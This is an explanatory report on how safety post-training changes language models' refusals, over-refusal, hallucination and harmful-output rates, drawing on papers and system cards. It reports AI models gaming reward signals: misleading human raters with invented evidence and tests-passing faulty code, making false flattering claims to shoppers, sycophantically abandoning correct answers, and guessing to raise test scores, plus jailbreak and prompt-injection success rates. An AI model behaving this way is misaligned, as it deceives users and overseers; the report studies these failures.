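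Suppose a request has a dangerous full answer with *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, a curt refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, and a safe overview with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview. Because the scores are multiplied, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation. But a useless refusal would also earn 0, so the method relies on giving good refusals some credit for helpfulness. A fully helpful answer with a minor violation (*h* = 1, *s* = 0.8) would earn 0.8, more than the overview.

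To test safe completion, Yuan and colleagues trained two models with a recipe similar to that of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. One model received refusal training and the other received safe-completion training, while the architecture, pretraining data, amount of safety training and other post-training were the same. Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by apparent intent into benign, malicious and dual-use, meaning the information could serve either purpose. It then graded the answers for safety and rated the safe ones for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4.

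The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on the others. Its helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. Part of the gain on malicious prompts comes from the scale, which scores a bare refusal 1, safety advice 2 and concrete alternatives 3. A model that declines and suggests something else therefore scores higher than one that only refuses, even if the user gets nothing they asked for.

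People also compared the models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of answers without seeing OpenAI's policy, so their ratings didn't depend on the rules used in training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking:

| Reviewers' judgement | Refusal-trained copy | Safe-completion copy | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is safe or borderline safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
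| Answer is the more helpful of the pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |
| Average safety rating, from 0 to 3 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |

The average safety rating rose by 0.06 in the controlled pair, where only the safety method changed, and by 0.13 between the released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. Changing the method alone therefore produced about half as large an improvement. This only roughly indicates how much of GPT-5 Thinking's gain came from the method, because the controlled pair used a different recipe from the released models and the method seems to work better on stronger models.

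The remaining failures were also less serious. Reviewers gave the lowest safety rating to a third fewer answers from the safe-completion copy than from the refusal-trained one. An automated grader found that the safe-completion copy's unsafe answers were less often of moderate or high severity. For 620 prompts related to biological risks, Yuan and colleagues give exact figures only for the released models. On those prompts, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The two controlled models were equally safe on the same prompts, and the safe-completion one was about half a point more helpful.

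On malicious requests for help with illicit activity, however, the safe-completion copy was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor. That would fit the reward, which can be higher for a helpful answer with a small violation than for a safer but less helpful one. Other researchers have since tried to keep a firm refusal and improve the content that accompanies it, as in *ALTSTEER* (2026).

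### How later training weakens refusals

Businesses often fine-tune a finished model on their own data to suit it to a particular job. This can weaken its safety training even when the data is harmless. In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two safety-trained open models on ordinary material such as maths problems, quiz questions and news stories. They measured the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer before and after, on three tests. The last two columns cover 12 fine-tuned copies of each model:

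| Model and test | Before | Average after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, BeaverTails | 4.0% | 22.4% | 8.6–41.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, AdvBench | 0.2% | 23.3% | 0.8–85.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, HEx-PHI | 4.0% | 22.2% | 5.0–62.0% |
| Qwen2-7B, BeaverTails | 3.6% | 19.2% | 6.0–43.1% |
| Qwen2-7B, AdvBench | 0.6% | 18.6% | 0.0–70.2% |
| Qwen2-7B, HEx-PHI | 4.7% | 30.8% | 6.0–64.7% |

On average, the rate of harmful outputs rose from roughly 1–5% to 19–31%, but the effect depended heavily on the training data. On AdvBench, Llama's rate was 0.8% after training to sort news stories by topic, but 85.6% after training on OpenHermes, a general collection of instructions and answers.

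Fraser and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning harms safety because of the training material or the process itself. They trained a small Llama model on human-written answers to general questions, then repeated the training with answers the model had written itself. Training on its own answers harmed safety much less, so new content or a new style seems to matter more than the process. When they ran the same safety test five times on the same model, the scores generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. Scores also differed between random seeds.

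Fraser and colleagues found no such loss in OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, whose harm score fell when they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's own service. They suspect that OpenAI applies extra safeguards during or after customers' fine-tuning. The developer of an open model can't do this once people have downloaded it, but whoever fine-tunes it can add protection afterwards. Aliev and colleagues brought rates of harmful output back below 1% by attaching a small network that detects harmful requests and triggers a refusal.

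Refusals may be so fragile because they depend mainly on the first few words of an answer. Aliev and colleagues cite this finding from earlier work by Qi, Panda and colleagues. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Once an answer has begun "I'm sorry, but I can't", even a model with little safety training will probably finish the refusal. Safety training can therefore change the opening and leave the rest of the model's behaviour mostly unchanged.

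The penalty used in RLHF for drifting from the starting model encourages this shortcut. For a whole answer, the logarithm in that penalty is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here *y*ₜ is token *t* of the answer, *y*₍<ₜ₎ is everything before it, and *T* is the answer's length. If the starting model would already finish a refusal it had begun, training only has to make its opening more likely. The later terms can stay near zero, which keeps the penalty small.

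Ordinary fine-tuning data consists mostly of direct answers, so it teaches the model to start by answering. That may be enough to make the model answer requests it would have refused, even if nothing in the data is harmful. Training a model on its own answers would probably change how it begins its responses less, which would fit Fraser and colleagues' result.

### Small models and fixed lists

Most of these experiments used open models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters, and size affects the results. Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that its 8-billion-parameter models needed a larger share of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter models to become about as safe, and were harder to make safe without over-refusal. Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern in their reward models. When they gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness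 fell by 7.4% in the smallest model, with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in the largest, with 52 billion. They warn that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

These experiments mostly use small models, so their results may overstate how much over-refusal safety training causes in the models most people use. There are exceptions, such as *Think Before Refusal* (2025), which studies over-refusal in 15 base models with up to 70 billion parameters. But outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's comparison, because they don't have the base model or the training data.

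The test prompts are limited too. Bianchi and colleagues measured over-refusal with 50 prompts, so one answer changed the rate by two percentage points. Fixed lists of prompts also can't adapt to a model's weaknesses as human testers can. Meta had testers attack successive versions of its 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and used the results in further training. The number of prompts that drew an answer violating safety guidelines fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per tester per hour, so a tester still found about one every two hours on average.

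## Why training on preferences can lower or raise falsehood

People who rate a model's answers can usually recognise a dangerous one, but they often can't tell whether a factual claim is true. Training on their preferences tends to remove the falsehoods they notice and can reward the ones they miss. Tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance also encourage guessing, even when the grader knows every answer.

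### The guessing argument

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that language models guess like this because guessing improves their test scores.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right, even if it picks a birthday at random from 365 days. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine grade this way.

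They propose charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence threshold stated in the instructions. Answering then beats abstaining when its expected score is above zero:

$$\begin{aligned} p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \;&\iff\; p(1-t) > (1-p)\,t \\ &\iff\; p > t \end{aligned}$$

With a threshold of *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. (Kalai and colleagues print the penalty as 2, but that would put the threshold at two-thirds.) A model that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. The Omniscience Index, which deducts one point for a wrong answer, corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

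Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on 40 of them, 70% on another 30 and 20% on the last 30. These are its expected results under three policies:

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 65 | 35 | 0 | 65 | −40 |
| Answer if more than 50% sure | 59 | 11 | 30 | 59 | 26 |
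| Answer if more than 75% sure | 38 | 2 | 60 | 38 | 32 |

Ordinary scoring ranks the policy with the most false answers first. The table also shows that abstaining removes right answers along with wrong ones. The 50% threshold removes 24 wrong answers and 6 right ones, but raising it to 75% removes only 9 more wrong answers and another 21 right ones.

The argument so far explains why a model would guess, but not why it lacks the answers. For that, Kalai and colleagues turn to the base model. They show that producing valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from errors. Take a collection that is half valid statements and half random errors, and use the base model to sort them, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

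$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are errors, and err_sort is the share of the collection that it sorts wrongly. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid statements and errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the cut-off. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small because there are 364 wrong dates for each correct one. Ordinary pretraining also keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict its training text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

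A base model will therefore make errors about facts that follow no pattern, even if every document it learned from is true. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Post-training can escape this bound by teaching the model to abstain. For this reason, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable. The theory does not determine whether post-training will raise or lower falsehood, since that depends on what developers reward.

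One weakness of the guessing argument is that it is based on test scores, which are different from training rewards. The people whose preferences shape the reward in RLHF may well prefer "I don't know" to a date they recognise as wrong. Kalai and colleagues explain why a developer watching leaderboards would tolerate guessing, but they don't measure how much hallucination this causes. The argument applies most directly to the newer kind of reinforcement learning, if an automatic checker gives a point for the correct answer and nothing for anything else.

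Another limit is that models are confident in many of their false answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this point with TruthfulQA, where models repeat common misconceptions. A model that gives 95% probability to a popular myth will still repeat it if the threshold for answering is 75%.

A later experiment also suggests that models don't always behave like exam candidates. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examines when GPT-4o abstains without being given a confidence threshold. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain, and at lower confidence it abstained more often. By the formula above, GPT-4o acted as though a wrong answer lost it about 3.3 points, so its training had not made it guess every time it was unsure.

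### What RLHF did to GPT-4

GPT-4 made a large gain on TruthfulQA only after RLHF, which is some of the best evidence that preference training can reduce falsehood. In one TruthfulQA example from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 correctly answers that you can teach an old dog new tricks. OpenAI did not check whether TruthfulQA questions had leaked into the RLHF data, so the true gain may be smaller.

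The training probably reduced falsehoods without adding knowledge, since the base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. A base model favours likely text, such as the proverb "you can't teach an old dog new tricks", but raters who know that old dogs can learn will prefer the correct answer. TruthfulQA's questions suit preference training because many involve well-known myths that a careful rater can spot.

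The same post-training worsened GPT-4's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy. OpenAI checked this on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, using the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options A to D. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

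Here *n_b* is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total. GPT-4's error rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterward, so the average gap grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

This may happen because the ideal solution to the RLHF objective raises the odds on whichever answer scores higher. Suppose the base model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and A is right on 70% of such questions. If the reward model scores A two points higher and β is 1, the odds on A rise from 2.3 to about 17, which is a probability of about 95%. The model's top answer is still A, which is still right 70% of the time, but the model is now overconfident by 25 points.

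Worse calibration therefore doesn't have to mean more false answers, and most users never see these probabilities. The probabilities also keep some of their information after post-training. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* rescales GPT-4o's probabilities with a simple method, and the rescaled values predict both the model's errors and its abstentions. But poor calibration makes confidence thresholds harder to use, since a model that gives 95% probability to answers that are right 70% of the time will answer when it should abstain.

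### When raters can't check the answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch. In the reading task, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, hired for the study, had the passage and three minutes to judge each answer. In the programming task, a small DeepSeek model wrote Python programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each one.

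For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments and another fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. For programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, which resembled the simple checks that students wrote themselves. RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct, but it changed the human verdicts a lot:

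| Human verdicts, before and after RLHF | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of outputs approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs judged correct | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so it compares results on the same questions. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so carelessness doesn't explain the rise. After RLHF, the model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments contained fewer contradictions. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test a student wrote.

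The reading results are less informative than they look. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), an article by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll in the blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, examined the code behind them. During training, the software cut the passages so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model lacked enough information to find the answer. The reward model was never given the passages, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

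The critics then retrained with the general reward model and gave both models the full passages. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not test the task-specific reward model or repeat the human judging.

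Wen and colleagues defend their design in a LessWrong reply, printed with *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, another version of the critique. They say that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that hiding the passage imitates raters who don't have time to check a long document. The second point is true of many raters, but a developer who wanted correct answers would be unlikely to train a model on questions it couldn't answer. The evidence for the programming result is stronger. The software also cut roughly a third of the programming problems, but even the critics would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

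Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied users who can't check a claim at all when they hear it. Their title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to the truth. They had a small Llama 3 model advise shoppers who could see only the prices of products. The researchers told the model that the cheapest product had the feature the shopper wanted, that it lacked it, or nothing about it either way. They compared the model before and after RLHF aimed at the shopper's immediate satisfaction:

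| What the model knew about the feature | Claimed it was present, before → after | Described its information correctly, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 87.5% → 97.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 61.9% → 25.8% |
| No information | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% |

A positive claim made without information was unsupported but could have been true by chance. RLHF made positive claims almost six times as common when the model knew that the feature was absent, and those claims were false. The training also made the model more accurate about features that were present. If the model knew whether each product in a shop had the feature, and more than about 78% of them did, the trained model would be right more often than the original. The same training could therefore appear to raise or lower accuracy, depending on the proportion of products in the test that had the feature.

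To see whether the model had lost track of the facts, Liang and colleagues also asked it a multiple-choice question about the feature and recorded the probability it gave to each option. Their Bullshit Index compares this probability, *b*, with the claim made to the shopper, *y*, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false":

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |\text{corr}(b, y)|$$

An index of 1 means the claims are unrelated to the model's own probabilities. A model that always lied would score 0, just like an honest one, because its claims would still depend on those probabilities. RLHF raised the index by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model's claims depended less on what it represented after RLHF, although it had not become much more confused about the products.

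This experiment probably overstates what RLHF does in general. The shopper rated the conversation before finding out what the product was like, so flattering falsehoods did not lower the rating. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, misleading forms of speech became only about 8–10% more frequent. Identifying them is also subjective, and people in the study agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance.

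### Sycophancy and the stages of training

Sycophancy causes falsehood when a model gives up a correct answer because a user suggests a wrong one. The usual explanation is that raters like answers that agree with them, but earlier studies disagreed about whether base models already behave this way. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from five families, including base models and models from successive stages of post-training.

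They separated a suggestion's influence from the firmness of the model's original answer. Firmness is the natural logarithm of the original answer's probability divided by the suggested answer's probability. If a base model gives these answers 60% and 15%, its firmness is log 4, or about 1.4. If a post-trained model gives them 95% and 1%, its firmness is about 4.6. A suggestion that lowers both figures by 2 will put the suggested answer ahead in the base model but not in the post-trained one. Counting changed answers would therefore make the post-trained model look less suggestible, even though the suggestion moved both models equally far.

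Yao and colleagues found that, even before post-training, every model shifted towards a claim placed in the prompt, and shifted further if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Base models largely kept their answers when told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", but every post-trained model gave up correct answers more often than its base model did. When the objection named an alternative answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers about as readily as uncertain ones, which looks more like compliance than a response to evidence.

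These were fairly small models answering multiple-choice questions, but the result explains some of the earlier disagreement. Studies will find sycophancy in base models if the prompt includes the user's opinion, and much more of it in chat models if the user objects after the answer.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied how post-training changes the link between what a model represents and what it answers. He used linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a fact from a model's internal activity, on six base models and their post-trained versions. The probes distinguished true from false statements containing a negation almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered poorly, and post-training corrected their answers.

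On another task, distinguishing German texts written by people from those written by AI, post-training instead made the models' answers worse on average. Probes could tell the two kinds of text apart, but the models' own answers did not reflect this. Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled examples from news texts to one model's fine-tuning data. Its answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but were reversed on chat messages. Even accurate training data can thus make a model less accurate on material unlike the examples.

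This fits GPT-4's equal exam scores before and after RLHF, and the advice the model gave shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study. In all these cases, post-training seems to have changed what the model said more than what it had learned.

### Training for truth directly

Another approach is to rank answers by estimated accuracy, without relying on raters to notice falsehoods. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues had a small Llama 2 model write several answers to each request and split them into separate claims. They scored the claims either against reference texts or by the model's confidence in them, then trained the model to prefer the answers with better scores. Its factual error rate was 58% lower for biographies and 40% lower for medical questions than that of Llama 2's chat model, which Meta had trained with ordinary RLHF.

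Scoring by confidence needs no reference texts, but it can reward a mistake that the model makes every time. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes the same weakness in methods that detect hallucinations by checking whether repeated answers agree. The error rate is the share of claims that are wrong, so it should be read alongside how much true information the answers contain.

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) identifies two ways in which ordinary post-training can raise falsehood. Human-written example answers may contain facts the model never learned, and training on them teaches it to make claims beyond what it has learned. Reward models then give higher scores to longer and more detailed answers, which leave more room for error. Lin and colleagues instead trained on the model's own answers to factual requests and added a separate preference for factual accuracy. The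 model became more factual and still followed instructions well. The harm from unfamiliar facts may take time to appear. Kalai and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered hallucination and later raised it.

Other methods reward abstention. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention *a*, answering has a higher expected score only when *p*, the probability of being right, exceeds *a*. Kalai and colleagues' penalty gives the same rule when *t* = *a*, so developers can discourage guessing by giving credit for "I don't know" instead of penalizing mistakes. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) applies this to reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Moderate credit substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. Changing the credit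 shifted the balance between accuracy and wrong answers, as in the hypothetical 100 questions.

A model could also keep answering but say how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the reward

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the confidence the model states. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is

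$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

The slope of the expected reward with respect to *q* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the model does best by stating *q* = *p*. The expected reward is then *p*², so it is highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues found that this reward made models much better calibrated with no loss of accuracy, while ordinary right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse. The model still gives false answers, and users have to notice the stated confidence and act on it.

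### Which results conflict

GPT-4's TruthfulQA score could improve while its calibration worsened because the score depends on which answer it chose, and calibration depends on how much probability it gave that answer. The TruthfulQA gain is also consistent with the shopping experiment, since a rater can recognise a popular myth but a shopper who sees only a price can't tell that a feature is missing. InstructGPT made up less when summarising a text that raters could check, whereas *FLAME* concerns facts a model has to supply from memory.

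The rise in false approvals that Wen and colleagues found could occur alongside the gains from factuality training, because a model can make fewer mistakes while the ones it still makes become harder to spot. Wen and colleagues measured how often people accepted a wrong answer, while Tian and colleagues measured how many claims were wrong.

On the reading task, Wen and colleagues found almost no gain in correctness, while their critics found a large one using the same questions and the same type of reward. The critics' account is more convincing on accuracy, since restoring the full passages made most of the difference. But 28% of the retrained model's answers were still wrong, and without new human judging we cannot tell whether people would catch those errors more or less often than before.

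## What developers report about successive models

Developers usually publish a system card with each major model, describing its tests and results. These cards contain the most detailed comparisons between generations, because developers can test both models without their outer safeguards and draw on real conversations that went wrong. Developers also choose the tests, the graders and the older model in each comparison. They report large but uneven drops in factual errors. Harmful outputs fell sharply from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but some later models did better in some categories of harm and worse in others.

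### Harmful outputs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-4 reported that the model responded to disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5 and followed policy 29% more often when users raised sensitive subjects, such as medical advice or self-harm. Both figures are relative changes, so a 29% increase could take the share of answers that followed policy from 70% to about 90%, or from 40% to about 52%.

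OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 as a fast model that replaced GPT-4o and a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, that replaced o3. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5 Thinking generally matched or beat o3 on difficult conversations. The fast model did better than GPT-4o on violent and non-violent wrongdoing but worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, and these differences were statistically significant.

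OpenAI credits the gains to safe-completion training. On the losses, it notes that o4-mini did about as badly on threatening hate speech, and that its own researchers judged the sexual outputs low in severity. Both points may be right, but OpenAI doesn't describe a similar review of the gains, which could also have come from a drop in minor violations.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the 15 August version of the fast model with the 3 October update. OpenAI presents them as versions of one model, so they probably share a base model, and most of the difference should come from post-training. The table shows the share of answers that broke OpenAI's policies, except in the first row, which shows toxic text.

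| Old model | New model | Test | Old rate | New rate | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | RealToxicityPrompts | 6.48% | 0.73% | −5.75 |
| o3 | GPT-5 Thinking | Adversarial prompts, non-violent crime | 1.5% | 0.5% | −1.0 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-5 (fast) | Adversarial prompts, non-violent crime | 6.3% | 6.6% | +0.3 |
| GPT-5, August | GPT-5, October | Adversarial prompts, non-violent crime | 7.4% | 4.3% | −3.1 |
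| GPT-5, August | GPT-5, October | Hard conversations, non-violent wrongdoing | 28.0% | 20.0% | −8.0 |
| GPT-5, August | GPT-5, October | Hard conversations, extremism | 6.7% | 7.5% | +0.8 |
| GPT-5, August | GPT-5, October | Hard conversations, emotional reliance | 49.3% | 2.4% | −46.9 |
| GPT-5, August | GPT-5, October | Hard conversations, mental health | 72.7% | 7.4% | −65.3 |

The October version did better in 12 of the 13 categories of hard conversation. It improved by far the most on mental health and emotional reliance, the two tests that OpenAI created for this update. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, which favours the new version. The median drop in harmful outputs across the other 11 categories was 5.3 points, which is probably a better guide to the update's overall effect.

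OpenAI gave no over-refusal rate for either version, so some of the improvement could have come from refusing more requests.

### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three sizes, the largest called Sol. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares it with four earlier reasoning models on the same hard conversations, without the outer safeguards that ChatGPT adds. The table gives the share of answers that broke policy. Its last two rows come from long conversations with simulated users who try to draw out bad answers.

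| Category | GPT-5.1 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.6 Sol | Change, 5.5 to Sol (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 4.5% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 6.0% | 6.6% | +0.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 3.8% | −3.7 |
| Hate | 19.2% | 7.3% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 1.8% | +1.8 |
| Self-harm | 7.4% | 3.9% | 1.3% | 8.3% | 5.5% | −2.8 |
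| Gore | 20.0% | 12.3% | 16.9% | 20.0% | 29.2% | +9.2 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 5.2% | −0.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 8.4% | 5.2% | 3.4% | 6.2% | 2.7% | −3.5 |
| Mental health, long conversations | 24.7% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 18.0% | 0.9% | −17.1 |
| Self-harm, long conversations | 9.6% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 13.2% | 14.4% | +1.2 |

Failure rates did not decline steadily from one model to the next. In the first eight categories, Sol did better than GPT-5.1 in four and worse in four. GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 in most of them, and its failure rate in long conversations about mental health was 12 times as high. Sol reversed that increase but was still six times as likely as GPT-5.4 to break policy in long conversations about self-harm.

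Some of the change in scores between models is noise. Every extremism score in OpenAI's July table is a multiple of 1/53 to three decimal places, which suggests that the test had only 53 conversations. GPT-5.5's rise from 0% to 7.5% would then come from four bad answers. The gore scores fit a set of 65 conversations. OpenAI considers gore the only category in which the GPT-5.6 models differ from their predecessors. Its gore policy covers graphic description, not help with violence, and failures in this category are among the less serious.

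In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on that model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the mental health and self-harm scores only measure whether an answer broke OpenAI's policy. He cares more about whether the answer helped or harmed the user.

Updates within a generation can change the rate of harmful output as much as a new generation does. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that model's August update, gives results for three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's previous fast model. On sexual content involving minors, the original broke policy in 17.1% of answers, the May version in 0.9% and the June version in 6.1%. Its successor, the August version of Sol, broke policy in 7.8%, which was much better than the original but worse than both updates.

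The next generation improved more consistently. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), Astra did as well as Sol or better on every test of harmful outputs that OpenAI ran with difficult requests. It was also less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental caveats, so it did not improve simply by refusing more. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the gains extend to conversations where no single request is openly harmful and the danger is clear only from context.

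Astra also resisted adversarial prompts much better than GPT-5.5 and Sol, but the fixed set of prompts gave it an advantage. OpenAI had generated them with attacker models instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, so it expected GPT-5.5 and Sol to do badly. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to make Astra's training data. Astra's results on that half show that its resistance extended beyond the attacks it was trained on, though these prompts had also targeted the older models. In a separate test, attackers who adapted to Astra's answers were less successful against it than against earlier models.

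The security company Gray Swan measured a related risk, that an agent will follow harmful instructions hidden in a web page or file it reads. It estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed at 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra with its safeguards on.

### Rates in ordinary use

To estimate how often Sol would break policy in ordinary use, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the final answer and had Sol write a new one. GPT-5.5 also wrote new answers for comparison, and an automated grader labelled both sets. Sol's estimated harassment rate was 8.6 per 100,000 answers. Between GPT-5.5 and Sol, disallowed sexual content rose from about 50 to about 70 per 100,000 answers, while disallowed answers about mental health fell from about 30 to about 20. OpenAI found no other significant changes.

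In the hard conversations, Sol's rate of disallowed sexual content was 5.2%, about 75 times the estimate for ordinary use. Its rate was slightly lower than GPT-5.5's in the hard conversations but higher in ordinary use. Mental health results improved under both methods, but the failure rate fell by 95% in the long simulated conversations and by only about 40% in ordinary ones. So a large improvement on hard cases may mean a much smaller one for most users, or none.

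In these estimates, OpenAI called a change significant if it had less than a 10% probability of arising by chance, and did not adjust for testing several categories. If ten categories had not changed, one would still look significant on average. The estimates also leave out anything Sol might have done earlier to steer the conversation, because only the last answer was replaced. But when OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the results with what GPT-5.5 had written, the estimated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for the rarest harms.

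At a rate of 0.07%, a billion answers would still include 700,000 with disallowed sexual content, though ChatGPT's outer safeguards should catch some before users see them.

In August, test results again differed from results in live use. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, OpenAI found that the updated Sol broke policy in 9.9% of its messages, compared with 3.3% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. The increase was significant, but OpenAI saw no rise in bad answers when it tried the model with real users. It released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy. The simulated users may have been unrealistic, or the trial with real users may have been too small to detect a change in something so rare.

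### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic tests each model both through its programming interface (API) with no added instructions and on claude.ai, where a system prompt gives the model standing instructions for every conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how much the results depend on which is used. In the table, a model fails on a harmful request if its answer helped with the harm, and fails in a conversation if it behaved inappropriately at any point.

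| Test | Setting | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, failures | API | 3.06% | 5.33% | +2.27 |
| Harmful requests, failures | claude.ai | 0.46% | 0.47% | +0.01 |
| Harmless requests, refusals | API | 0.01% | 0% | −0.01 |
| Harmless requests, refusals | claude.ai | 0.59% | 0.34% | −0.25 |
| Child safety conversations, failures | API | 12% | 16% | +4 |
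| Child safety conversations, failures | claude.ai | 2% | 0% | −2 |
| Suicide and self-harm conversations, failures | API | 42% | 40% | −2 |
| Suicide and self-harm conversations, failures | claude.ai | 0% | 6% | +6 |

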